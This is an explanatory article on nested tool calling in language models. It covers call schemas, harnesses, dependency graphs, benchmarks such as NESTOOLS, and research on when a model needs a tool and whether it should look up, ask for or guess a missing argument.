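# Nested tool calling in language models: recognising missing information and chaining tools

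## What is a nested tool call?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can draft an email, but on its own it cannot send one or look up the current weather. Developers extend such models with tools, which are named functions outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking service. In a tool call, the model writes structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, the values the function needs to run. Other software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

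A request often takes more than one tool call, and the calls are nested when one needs a value that another returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move next week's meeting with the head of sales to Thursday. The calendar tool needs a meeting identifier, which the user has never seen. To find the meeting, the assistant needs the name of the head of sales, which is in a staff directory. It therefore has to query the directory, then search the calendar, then change the entry. Developers also use "nested" for a call that runs inside another call, which is a different arrangement.

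### How a single call works

The developer first describes each tool in a schema, a structured description of its name, purpose and parameters. In the weather example from OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling*, the schema gives the name `get_weather`, a sentence about what the function does, and two required parameters: a location, as free text, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. OpenAI's software inserts the schemas into the system message, the instructions that the model reads along with the user's words. The schemas therefore take up room in the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and the developer pays for them as input. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

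Given the schema and the user's question, the model produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is also text. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, a programmer's account of a tool-calling fault, explains that the server combines the conversation and the tool list into one long prompt with special marker tokens. The model was trained on many examples of this format, so at some point it generates the sequence that the surrounding software reads as a call. In Anthropic's format for its Claude models, described in *Handle tool calls*, a call has an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments.

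Ordinary text generation does not guarantee that those arguments fit the schema. A developer can let the model write freely and check the call afterwards, or use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing any token (a word or a fragment of one) that would break the schema. Ronacher found that when Claude Opus 4.8 continued one user's long coding session, it failed around 20% of the time because it added invented fields to otherwise correct file edits. Strict enforcement of the schema removed the fault in Ronacher's runs.

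The harness is the software that receives the call, extracts the arguments, runs the function and sends back the tool result. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything and receives only a tool's schema and results, not its code. The harness is usually part of the developer's application. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and repeats the cycle of calls and results there before the application gets a reply.

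The harness then sends the model a new request, which contains the earlier messages, the model's call and the tool result. Now the model can answer the user or emit another call, and the cycle repeats until it stops calling tools. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, put this compactly. They write a tool as $t_i = \{n_i, d_i, p_i, e_i\}$: a name, documentation, parameters and an executable function. For a user's query $q$, the model samples its output $s$ from

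$$P_M(s \mid q, (n_1, d_1, p_1), \dots, (n_n, d_n, p_n)).$$

The executable part $e_i$ does not appear in this expression, because the model cannot read it. If the output contains a call $c$, the harness computes the result $r_i = e_i(\mathrm{args}_i)$, and the model continues from $P_M(s' \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c, r_i)$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools. Chaining depends on this last step, because the next output is conditioned on $r_i$, so the next call can use a value from it.

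Developers can use tools written by others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A service that follows the standard publishes a list of its tools and runs them on request, so any harness that supports MCP can use them. Each request includes the tool's name and arguments, for example `search` with the query "otters". The release post for the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the standard's main programming kits.

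That version, from July 2026, also made the protocol stateless, meaning that it keeps no session between requests. If a service has to store data across requests, such as a half-filled shopping basket, its tool can return an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The design therefore relies on models being able to nest calls. The maintainers write that explicit handles worked better than hidden session state because the model can see a handle and carry it from tool to tool.

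### Two senses of nesting

In most benchmarks, nesting means that one call's result becomes another call's argument, so passing a handle along counts. The calls can run in separate cycles, with the model reading each result before it makes the next call.

In the other sense, one call runs inside another. The outer call might submit a short program that calls several tools, which is known as programmatic tool calling. Or it might start a subagent, a second model that often has its own tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares programmatic tool calling with the standard format on a task that takes two calls. In the standard format, the model has to produce two separate outputs, each a call in JSON, a common text format for structured data, while in the programmatic format it writes a single Python expression that resolves both calls in one run.

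The two senses often overlap. *HyperTool* (2026) describes a tool that accepts blocks of code, including a category of block for linear chains. In these blocks, each tool's output goes straight into the next tool as an argument, and the intermediate results stay out of the model's main reasoning. Such a chain is nested in both senses. A program that runs two unrelated searches is nested only because its calls run inside another call. When a model reads a handle and passes it back, the call is nested only through its argument.

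In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the model can also write several calls in one turn, using a reference such as "the identifier of the first event found by call 1" in place of a value it doesn't have yet. The executor, the part of the harness that runs the calls, works out the order and substitutes the real values. No call runs inside another, but the model writes the later call before seeing the earlier result. Reading each result first takes an extra model output per step, but it lets the model change its plan if a search finds nothing.

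### A worked example

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *NESTOOLS*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, 830 of which contain calls nested through their arguments. In one of these, the user asks how much of the best-selling wine in California on 8 October 2023 was exported that day by its country of origin. Answering the question takes three calls.

| Call | Arguments | Source of each value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
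| 1. `get_top_selling_wine` | location: California; date: 2023-10-08 | the user; the user | Ramey Chardonnay; 1570 |
| 2. `get_product_origin` | product: Ramey Chardonnay | call 1 | USA |
| 3. `get_export_quantity` | location: USA; product: Ramey Chardonnay; date: 2023-10-08 | call 2; call 1; the user | 10783 |

The user supplied a place and a date, but not the name of the wine or the country it comes from, both of which the export tool requires. So the model cannot begin with the export tool, although it is the only one of the three tools that returns what the user asked for.

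A model can call the tools in the right order and still make mistakes. The first tool returns a name and a sales figure, but only the name is needed later. The export tool has a `location` parameter, and a model might fill it with California, the location in the request. The call would be well formed, but it would look up exports for California instead of the wine's country of origin. Guessing that the wine is American would also be risky, even if plausible, because the best-selling wine in California could come from any country.

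In a dependency graph, each call is a node, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second uses the first one's result. Here, arrows run from the wine lookup to both the origin lookup and the export lookup, and from the origin lookup to the export lookup. The export lookup uses the wine's name directly and also depends on it indirectly, through the country. Because each call needs the results of the calls before it, no two of the three can run at the same time.

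The graph also gives a measure of difficulty. In Han and colleagues' definition, a call that uses no earlier result has depth 1, and any other call is one level deeper than the call it draws on. A task's nesting depth is the depth of its deepest call, so the wine task has depth 3. Other benchmarks count depth differently, so their figures are hard to compare directly.

Han and colleagues could not run their tools, which exist only as descriptions. The export figure is invented, and the models under test never see "Ramey Chardonnay". Where a value should come from an earlier call, the models write a placeholder that gives that call's number. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can connect the calls correctly in advance, but not whether it can pick out the right item from a long, untidy result.

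The way Han and colleagues generated the tasks is instructive too. Their reasoning was that language models have seen little nested tool calling but a great deal of computer code, in which functions routinely take other functions' results. They therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write the tools as Python functions and the task as a short program. At first they asked for one function inside another, in the style `func1(func2(...))`. The expressions grew long, and when a function returned several values it was unclear which one the outer function should take. They switched to giving every returned value a name and using that name in later lines. With descriptive names in place of their numbered ones, the wine chain reads:

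```
wine, sales = get_top_selling_wine("California", "2023-10-08")
country = get_product_origin(wine)
exports = get_export_quantity(country, wine, "2023-10-08")
```

The name `wine` appears in both later lines. The sales figure, `sales`, never appears again.

### The formal version

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) gives a general definition in which a solution to a user request $x$ is a directed acyclic graph $G_x = (C_x, E_x)$. The set $C_x = \{c_1, \dots, c_K\}$ holds the calls, and each call $c_k = (f_k, a_k)$ pairs a tool $f_k$ with its arguments $a_k$. Running $c_k$ returns an observation $o_k$. The set $E_x$ contains the pair $(c_i, c_j)$ when $c_j$ depends on the result of $c_i$. "Acyclic" means that no call depends on its own result, either directly or through other calls.

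The arguments of a nested call are then a function of the request and of earlier results:

$$a_j = \phi_j(x, o_{i_1}, \dots, o_{i_m}),$$

where $c_{i_1}, \dots, c_{i_m}$ are the calls it depends on. For the wine task, $a_1 = \phi_1(x)$, $a_2 = \phi_2(x, o_1)$ and $a_3 = \phi_3(x, o_1, o_2)$. The function $\phi_2$ does nothing more than copy the first of two returned values. In other tasks it may have to pick one entry from a list of fifty or convert a date into another format. The graph shows that a dependency exists but not how hard $\phi_j$ is to compute, so two tasks with the same graph can differ a good deal in difficulty.

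The same notation separates four kinds of task.

| Kind | Calls | Relation between the calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | one | none | the temperature in London |
| Parallel | two or more | none, so they can run at the same time | the temperature in London and in Paris |
| Sequential | two or more | a fixed order | save a document, then close the program |
| Nested | two or more | a result fills a later argument | find the wine, then its country |

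Nested calls are always sequential, but calls can be sequential without being nested. For example, a program must be closed after a save, even though closing it needs no value from the save. The executor in *Small agents should know what their tools do* handles both cases: it orders two calls when one refers to the other, and also when one changes a resource that the other then reads or changes. Developers use looser terms. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* uses "parallel" for calls within a single turn and "compositional" for calls in sequence.

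These distinctions matter when reading test scores. Popescu and colleagues point out that API-Bank, an early benchmark, consists mostly of single calls. In the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) that they use, tasks with several calls are parallel, with no dependencies ($E_x = \varnothing$), so a model can do well on them without carrying a value from one call to the next. BFCL's "Multiple" category is named for the number of tools on offer, and each of its tasks needs only one call. NESTful, by contrast, consists of nested sequences. In one of its tasks, a first call turns the list 1 to 5 into a string, and a second call takes that string as its argument and replaces the spaces with underscores.

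Sometimes a developer can remove the dependency. OpenAI advises merging functions that always run in sequence. For example, if marking a location always follows looking it up, the lookup function can also mark it. The model then makes only one call and doesn't have to pass a value from one call to the next. This works only for pairs that the developer can foresee.

### From single calls to loops

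*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely known model to learn tool use largely by itself, but the model could not chain calls. The researchers had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible calls into ordinary web text. It could call five tools: a question-answering system (itself a language model), a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. The researchers ran every call and measured the model's error in predicting the words that followed. They kept a call only if including it with its result gave an error lower, by at least a set threshold, than both the error with no call and the error with the call but no result. They then trained GPT-J further on the annotated text. In use, when the model produced an arrow symbol, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let it continue. After "Out of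 1400 participants, 400 (or", a calculator call returned 0.29 and the model continued with "29%". Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on three tests of completing factual statements. But the researchers had generated the calls for each tool independently, so the training text contained no example of one tool's output serving as another's input. They also allowed at most one call per input in the evaluations, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly without producing an answer.

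Later systems put the model in a loop. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) credits ReAct, a method from the same period, with the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing that most agent frameworks still follow. An agent here is a model that keeps calling tools until it finishes a task. Early commercial versions were basic. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, from 2024, told developers to stop generation at the tag that closed a call, run the function and paste the result back in as text. Current interfaces do much of this work automatically, and a single response can contain no calls, one or several. In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar shift in research, from whether a model can format one correct call to whether it can coordinate many over a long task. In their formal account, the model at each step picks either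 a tool with its arguments or a "finish" action that delivers the answer. Chaining needs no separate mechanism, because the model bases each choice on a history that includes every earlier result. Endless calling is still a concern. Anthropic caps the number of cycles its servers will run for one request. At the cap, the servers return the unfinished work to the application, which can send it back for the model to continue.

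## Can a model tell when it needs a tool?

In the wine task, a model could skip looking up the origin of Ramey Chardonnay if it had learned it in training. It would have to look up a meeting identifier in a private calendar, which it cannot have seen. Sometimes only the user has the missing detail, so no tool can supply it. Research on tool necessity deals mostly with less clear cases, where a model may or may not manage without a tool.

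### Reasons for needing a tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, distinguish three reasons a model may need a tool. The computation may be too large for the model, which can work out 235 × 48 but not the product of two twelve-digit numbers. The model may not know a fact, such as the date of an obscure treaty. Or the procedure may be too long to trace reliably. A model that can predict the output of `print(2+3)` has all the rules it needs to follow a 20-step program, but its errors accumulate over the steps.

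Earlier benchmarks judged the need for a tool from the query alone. MetaTool (2023) tests whether models can tell when a query calls for a tool. Its prompt, which *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reproduces, lists four fixed reasons to use one: real-time or external data, specialised inputs or outputs, domain tasks beyond the model, and personalisation. SMART (2025) addresses tool overuse, which *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) describes as calling tools for queries that agents could answer without them. In this line of work, human annotators or a strong language model label each query once, for all models. A single label works for a question about today's weather, which every model has to look up, but not for 867 × 671, which one model may get right every time and another only occasionally.

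### Necessity for a particular model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define necessity by what a given model can do. They run a model $f$ on a question $x$ without tools $N$ times and set

$$n_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all } N \text{ answers are correct,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $N = 10$, a tool counts as necessary if the model fails even once in ten attempts. The standard is strict because a model that is only sometimes right can still benefit from help. A model that answers a question correctly 93% of the time has only about an even chance of answering correctly all ten times, since $0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$. Raising $N$ from 5 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%.

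Cheng and colleagues tested four open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether each model called it. The table shows the two kinds of error as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: called without need | Arithmetic: needed, not called | TruthfulQA: called without need | TruthfulQA: needed, not called |
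|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Together, the errors affect 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Whether a model calls tools too often or too rarely can vary by domain. Qwen3-8B heavily overuses the calculator but underuses search, while Qwen3-4B leans slightly the opposite way on each tool. A general instruction to call tools less often would therefore help Qwen3-8B with arithmetic but hurt it on factual questions.

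By the same counts, never calling a tool would match measured need better than the model's own choices do in seven of the eight combinations of model and domain. Qwen3-8B, for example, makes the wrong decision about calling the calculator on 41.7% of problems. If it never called the calculator, it would be wrong only on the 14.5% where it needs one. This comparison weighs unneeded and missed calls equally, although an unneeded call wastes time and money while a missed one can produce a wrong answer.

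### What instructions can change

An obvious remedy is to tell the model when to use its tools. Sun and colleagues tested this with When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments, six for each of their three reasons. Tasks in 15 of the environments need a single step. Tasks in the other three need three steps, each depending on the one before, such as computing $x = 40 - 10$, then $y = x + 5$, then $z = y - 19$. The test set has 2,700 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

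Without prompt instructions on how often to use tools, the models made roughly one to two calls per single-step task. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of easy tasks without tools. Sun and colleagues also count Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls as overuse. This is less convincing because that model solves only 37% of easy tasks without tools.

Asking the models to use tools "only if necessary" reduced calls by just 4.2%. Telling them that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly had a larger effect, but it suppressed necessary calls too. To measure this, Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task:

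$$\frac{\Delta \text{Acc}}{-\Delta \text{TC}}.$$

Averaged over the six models, the "sparingly" prompt lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points per tool call avoided on easy tasks and by 31.5 points on hard ones. The two Llama models, however, became slightly more accurate overall as they made fewer calls.

Having models reason about whether they need a tool before acting had mixed results. The Qwen models made fewer unneeded calls but still did worse on hard tasks. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call, so the drop is weak evidence of how well it judges when it needs one.

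### Reading necessity from hidden states

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers. For a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$\sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. A probe for tool necessity gives values near 1 when $h$ lies far along the "needed" direction.

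Sun and colleagues trained one probe per model on 900 tasks, labelling a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. The probe read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Across the six models, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above one that does not, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.94 even for Llama-3.3-70B, which stopped calling tools when it reasoned.

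Cheng and colleagues trained two probes for each model, one to detect whether a tool was necessary and one to detect whether the model was about to call it, and both often worked. They compared the directions the probes learned using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a model's internal signal of need directly drove its calls, the two directions should align. They partly aligned in some middle layers, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic, but were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, where the model computes its next output. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity at the final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

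Cheng and colleagues located the errors by following each question from measured need to the necessity probe's reading and then to the model's action. Most mismatches arose at the second step, where the probe's reading was correct but the model's action did not match it. They call this a knowing-doing gap. Many of these cases had probe readings close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty about the need does not explain them.

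The geometry is weaker evidence for such a gap than it may appear, because two randomly chosen directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. And because the researchers trained the necessity probe to match measured need, its output will tend to match need more closely than the model's behaviour does, whether or not the model uses the same information. Pushing the hidden state along the "about to call" direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, so that direction influences the action. There is no comparable test for the necessity direction, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result is correlational.

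The probe is still useful. Cheng and colleagues used it to control decoding, forcing the token that opens a tool call when the probe indicated need and blocking it otherwise. On held-out arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.58% to 9.42%, which is also lower than its mismatch when it never calls a tool. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 30.49% to 19.92%. Llama-3.1-8B also improved in both domains.

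Sun and colleagues' gentler method, Probe and Prefill, uses the probe's output to choose how the model's reply begins. The software inserts either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence stating that the model needs one. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. A threshold on the probe's output sets how readily the software discourages calls. At the middle setting, calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas the "sparingly" prompt reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. With Probe and Prefill, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama models often did not follow the opening sentence.

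On the chained tasks, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. With the best threshold, Qwen3-4B made 75% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.3%. A necessity signal can also lengthen a chain. Llama-3.3-70B, which had been calling tools too rarely, made 82% more calls, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

Asking the model whether it needs a tool works less well than using a probe. Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-4B's own yes-or-no answer to control the same opening sentences. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.4% with the probe. When Cheng and colleagues asked their version of the question, Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no tool for any of the TruthfulQA questions. Asking also changed what the models did next in up to 49% of cases. A benchmark that asks the question directly, as MetaTool does, may therefore measure something different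 from a model's ordinary behaviour.

### Do models "already know"?

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper claims that models already know when to call tools. A high AUROC shows that a probe can predict failure from the hidden state, but not that the model has assessed its own ability. Long sums are harder than short ones for every model, so a probe could do well by detecting the length of the sum.

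To test whether their original probe was only picking up on task difficulty, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe just to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold, the original probe reached 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 tool calls per task, compared with 82.2% and 0.469 for the difficulty probe. At other thresholds, neither was clearly ahead. They conclude that labels based on a model's own failures add something, but that the result does not show that the original probe is independent of surface cues to difficulty.

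Factual questions are a better test because their wording reveals less about their difficulty, and the signal is weaker on them. On Llama-3.1-70B, Cheng and colleagues' necessity probe reached a correlation of 0.4 with measured need at 86% of the positions they examined for arithmetic, but at only 40% for TruthfulQA. When Sun and colleagues trained probes on six sets of open-domain search questions, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.84. Even a weak signal can save calls, though. On one of these sets, Probe and Prefill cut searches by 56% while accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%.

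*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of whether a factual answer would be correct by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt alone. Hidden states were much more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The proposed explanation is that the model itself decides whether to refuse, whereas correctness depends on how its output relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation. By the same logic, the "about to call" direction should be easy to find and the "needed" direction harder, which fits Cheng and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA.

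*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines which tool a request calls for, rather than whether it needs one. A separate text encoder given only the request identified the tool about as well as the model's hidden state did. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of a model's visible answer matched or beat probes of its hidden states. This second result applies less directly to whether a model needs a tool, because Sun and colleagues probe the model before it answers.

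However, some evidence suggests that hidden states can hold more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify what a request requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B outperformed a words-only classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. This result doesn't establish whether the extra information describes the model's limits or the request itself. A more direct test would compare how well a model's hidden states predict its own failures with how well they predict another model's.

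### Frontier models

Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of closed commercial models, so the probe results come from open models, most of them small. What researchers can compare in closed models is behaviour and stated judgement. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, did this with 1,076 tasks. In one condition the model could not act and had to list the tools it would need. In the other it worked normally, and the researchers recorded the tools it called. They scored each set of tools $X$ against the required set $T$ by

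$$J(X, T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|},$$

with a score of 1 when both are empty. Where a task needs no tool, the average score is thus the share of tasks on which the model listed or called none.

| Model | No tool needed: judgement | No tool needed: action | Mixed tasks: judgement | Mixed tasks: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 86.0 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 85.5 | 50.1 |
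| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.7 | 41.3 | 74.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 44.7 | 14.5 | 61.8 | 55.8 |

For tasks that plainly required outside data, all four models scored above 96 on judgement. The gap between judgement and action appears in the other tasks and is widest for the OpenAI models. GPT-5 recognised 94% of the tasks that needed no tool but called a tool in over 40% of them. Mixed tasks, which combine steps that need a tool with steps that do not, are the closest to nested calling because most involve several hops. On these tasks, GPT-5's actions matched the required tools far less well than its stated plan did. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Li and colleagues used one set of labels for all models, so some of the "unnecessary" calls may have been sensible for the model that made them.

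Soni found nearly the opposite pattern. ToolFailBench has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that do not, from fields such as finance and medicine. Of 19 models, 17 called a tool on fewer than 2% of the tasks that needed none, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, called one on 78% and 98% of those tasks. Underuse was more common than overuse. Every model, including Grok 4.3, the best performer overall, skipped between 12% and 29% of the calls it needed.

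Different test conditions probably explain much of the disagreement over Claude Sonnet 4.5. Soni's prompt told models when to call a tool and when to answer directly. Li and colleagues built their no-tool tasks around existing tools for jobs such as translation and summarising, which a language model can do itself. Using a translation tool for a translation is understandable when one is available. A model's rate of overuse depends on the tools and instructions it receives, so a figure from one benchmark does not carry over to another.

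Models can also underuse tools in long research tasks. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved biomedical questions, DeepSeek-V4 answered 31.3% of questions without calling any tool. On a harder set, it made no tool calls in 62% of its runs.

### Why models call too often

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied why models overuse a Python interpreter when solving mathematics problems. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem to estimate how often a model could solve it without the tool. Calls did not become rarer as this success rate rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it almost always solved unaided. On problems it almost never solved, it often made no call, which the researchers attribute to false confidence in a wrong solution.

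Larger models were similarly insensitive to whether they needed the tool. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, six models that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 averaged 0.53 tool calls per problem on those they usually solved without tools and 0.58 on the rest. With access to the tool, their accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the first group and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the second. Some of both changes may be due to chance, because the researchers grouped the problems by the models' scores without tools. Lucky runs would have put some problems in the first group, and unlucky runs would have put others in the second.

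Zeng and colleagues trace part of the habit to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers commonly reward only a correct final answer. During such training, the average for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems rose from 2.2 rounds of tool calls to 6.8. A short derivation shows why. Suppose a correct answer is worth $R$ and each unit of cost $C$ subtracts $\lambda$. A call then pays when

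$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{memory}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{memory}}).$$

If the reward includes no penalty for tool calls, $\lambda$ is zero and so is the right-hand side. Any increase in the chance of success, even a hundredth of a percentage point, then justifies a call, so a model that calls a tool for such a small gain is acting correctly under the reward it was trained on.

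To check this, the researchers continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. Across three benchmarks, the 7B model's average fell from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, and its accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower than under the original reward. But on one set of competition problems, accuracy fell further, from 40.0% to 35.8%, so some of the extra calls had been helping.

### When is a call worth making?

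Necessity alone does not settle whether to call, because the tool may not help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate need from utility and affordability. They score each task from 0 to 1, once with the tool forbidden ($s^{\text{NT}}$) and once with it compulsory ($s^{\text{AT}}$). There is a need if $s^{\text{NT}}$ falls below an acceptable level. The utility of the call is

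$$\Delta^{\star}(x) = s^{\text{AT}}(x) - s^{\text{NT}}(x),$$

which can be negative. It can never exceed $1 - s^{\text{NT}}(x)$, so a model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain. Affordability concerns cost: with a budget of $K$ calls, the best policy spends them on the $K$ tasks with the largest positive gains.

In one experiment, models described 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 350 of the descriptions showed a need for search, and searching improved 44% of those. Searching made 32% of the other 150, which were already good, worse. When the model decided for itself whether to search, it did so in 30% of cases and scored 0.72. Choosing the better of the two outcomes for every task would have given 0.81, with searches in 61% of cases. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when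 required to search and 0.85 when it decided for itself, against a best possible 0.94. That best possible score is somewhat too high, because picking the better of two runs also benefits from random variation between them.

Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the six open models. The classifiers predicted need better than most of the models' own statements did, and ranking tasks by predicted need generally improved results under a limited budget. They predicted utility much less well, probably because need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the search returns and how the model uses it. In a chain, this uncertainty applies at every step, because the model must choose each call before seeing whether the result is usable.

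Wang and colleagues' 2026 position paper is stricter, arguing that agents should call tools only when epistemically necessary. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) summarises this as calling a tool when internal reasoning alone cannot resolve the uncertainty in a task. An agent can fail either by answering directly despite missing evidence or by delegating what it could have settled itself. The rule usefully ties calls to the model's state of knowledge, but a model that is confidently wrong has no uncertainty to resolve. Zeng and colleagues' hardest problems suggest that this happens where tools matter most.

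Calling a tool can also be worthwhile when the model could probably answer alone. Unlike arithmetic, some facts change, so a model may give the same interest rate every time it is asked and still be wrong because the rate moved after its training. ToolFailBench imitates this situation with tools that return values contradicting what a model is likely to have memorised. Search also helps strong models on average. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), it raised the accuracy of all five frontier models tested by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

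A tool result can also give the user a source to check, which an answer from memory lacks. But a model can call tools often and still rarely cite sources. In *OpenBioRQ*, GLM-5.1 made the most calls, averaging 12.6 per question, and had a citation rate of 3.9%, compared with 38.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Extra calls can also make a model's answers worse, because the results may be wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a test in which four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, received misleading search results for questions they had answered correctly without search. They abandoned the correct answer in 33% to 40% of cases. The exact rates are uncertain because each model started with only 90 questions, and those it got wrong without search were then excluded.

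The case for verification is strongest when the next call will change something. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready for the decision, and gather or test more if it is not. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) applies a similar standard to actions such as refunds. Suppose an agent is about to refund a charge, C2, which it believes is a duplicate because it has looked up another charge, C1, for the same amount. Nothing it has retrieved shows that C2 is a duplicate or still eligible for a refund. By this standard, the agent should query C2 first, even if its guess is right.

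## When a detail or a tool is missing, does the model look it up, ask or guess?

Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to a trading account to buy 100 shares at $150 each. The order tool requires a stock symbol, but the user hasn't named a company. The assistant can look for the symbol with another tool, ask the user, say that it cannot place the order, or invent a symbol and go ahead.

The right response depends partly on who holds the information. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*. To book a cinema ticket, the model needs a showtime, which another tool can supply. To work out the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest, it needs the deposit and the length of the loan, which only the user can supply. Even after a lookup, the model may still guess. In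 the cinema example, it books the first showing on the list, although the user expressed no preference.

It also matters whether the next action can be undone. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use a rule from decision theory that makes this precise. Let $p$ be the probability that acting is right, $c_{\text{FP}}$ the cost of acting wrongly, and $c_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of holding back when acting would have been right. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$ and holding back one of $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$, so acting is the better choice when

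$$p \geq \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}.$$

Yamin and colleagues study decisions such as whether to offer a struggling student support, but the same rule applies to guessing an argument. If a wrong share order is ten times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should guess only when it is at least 91% sure. A mistaken search does almost no harm, so the threshold for a search is close to zero.

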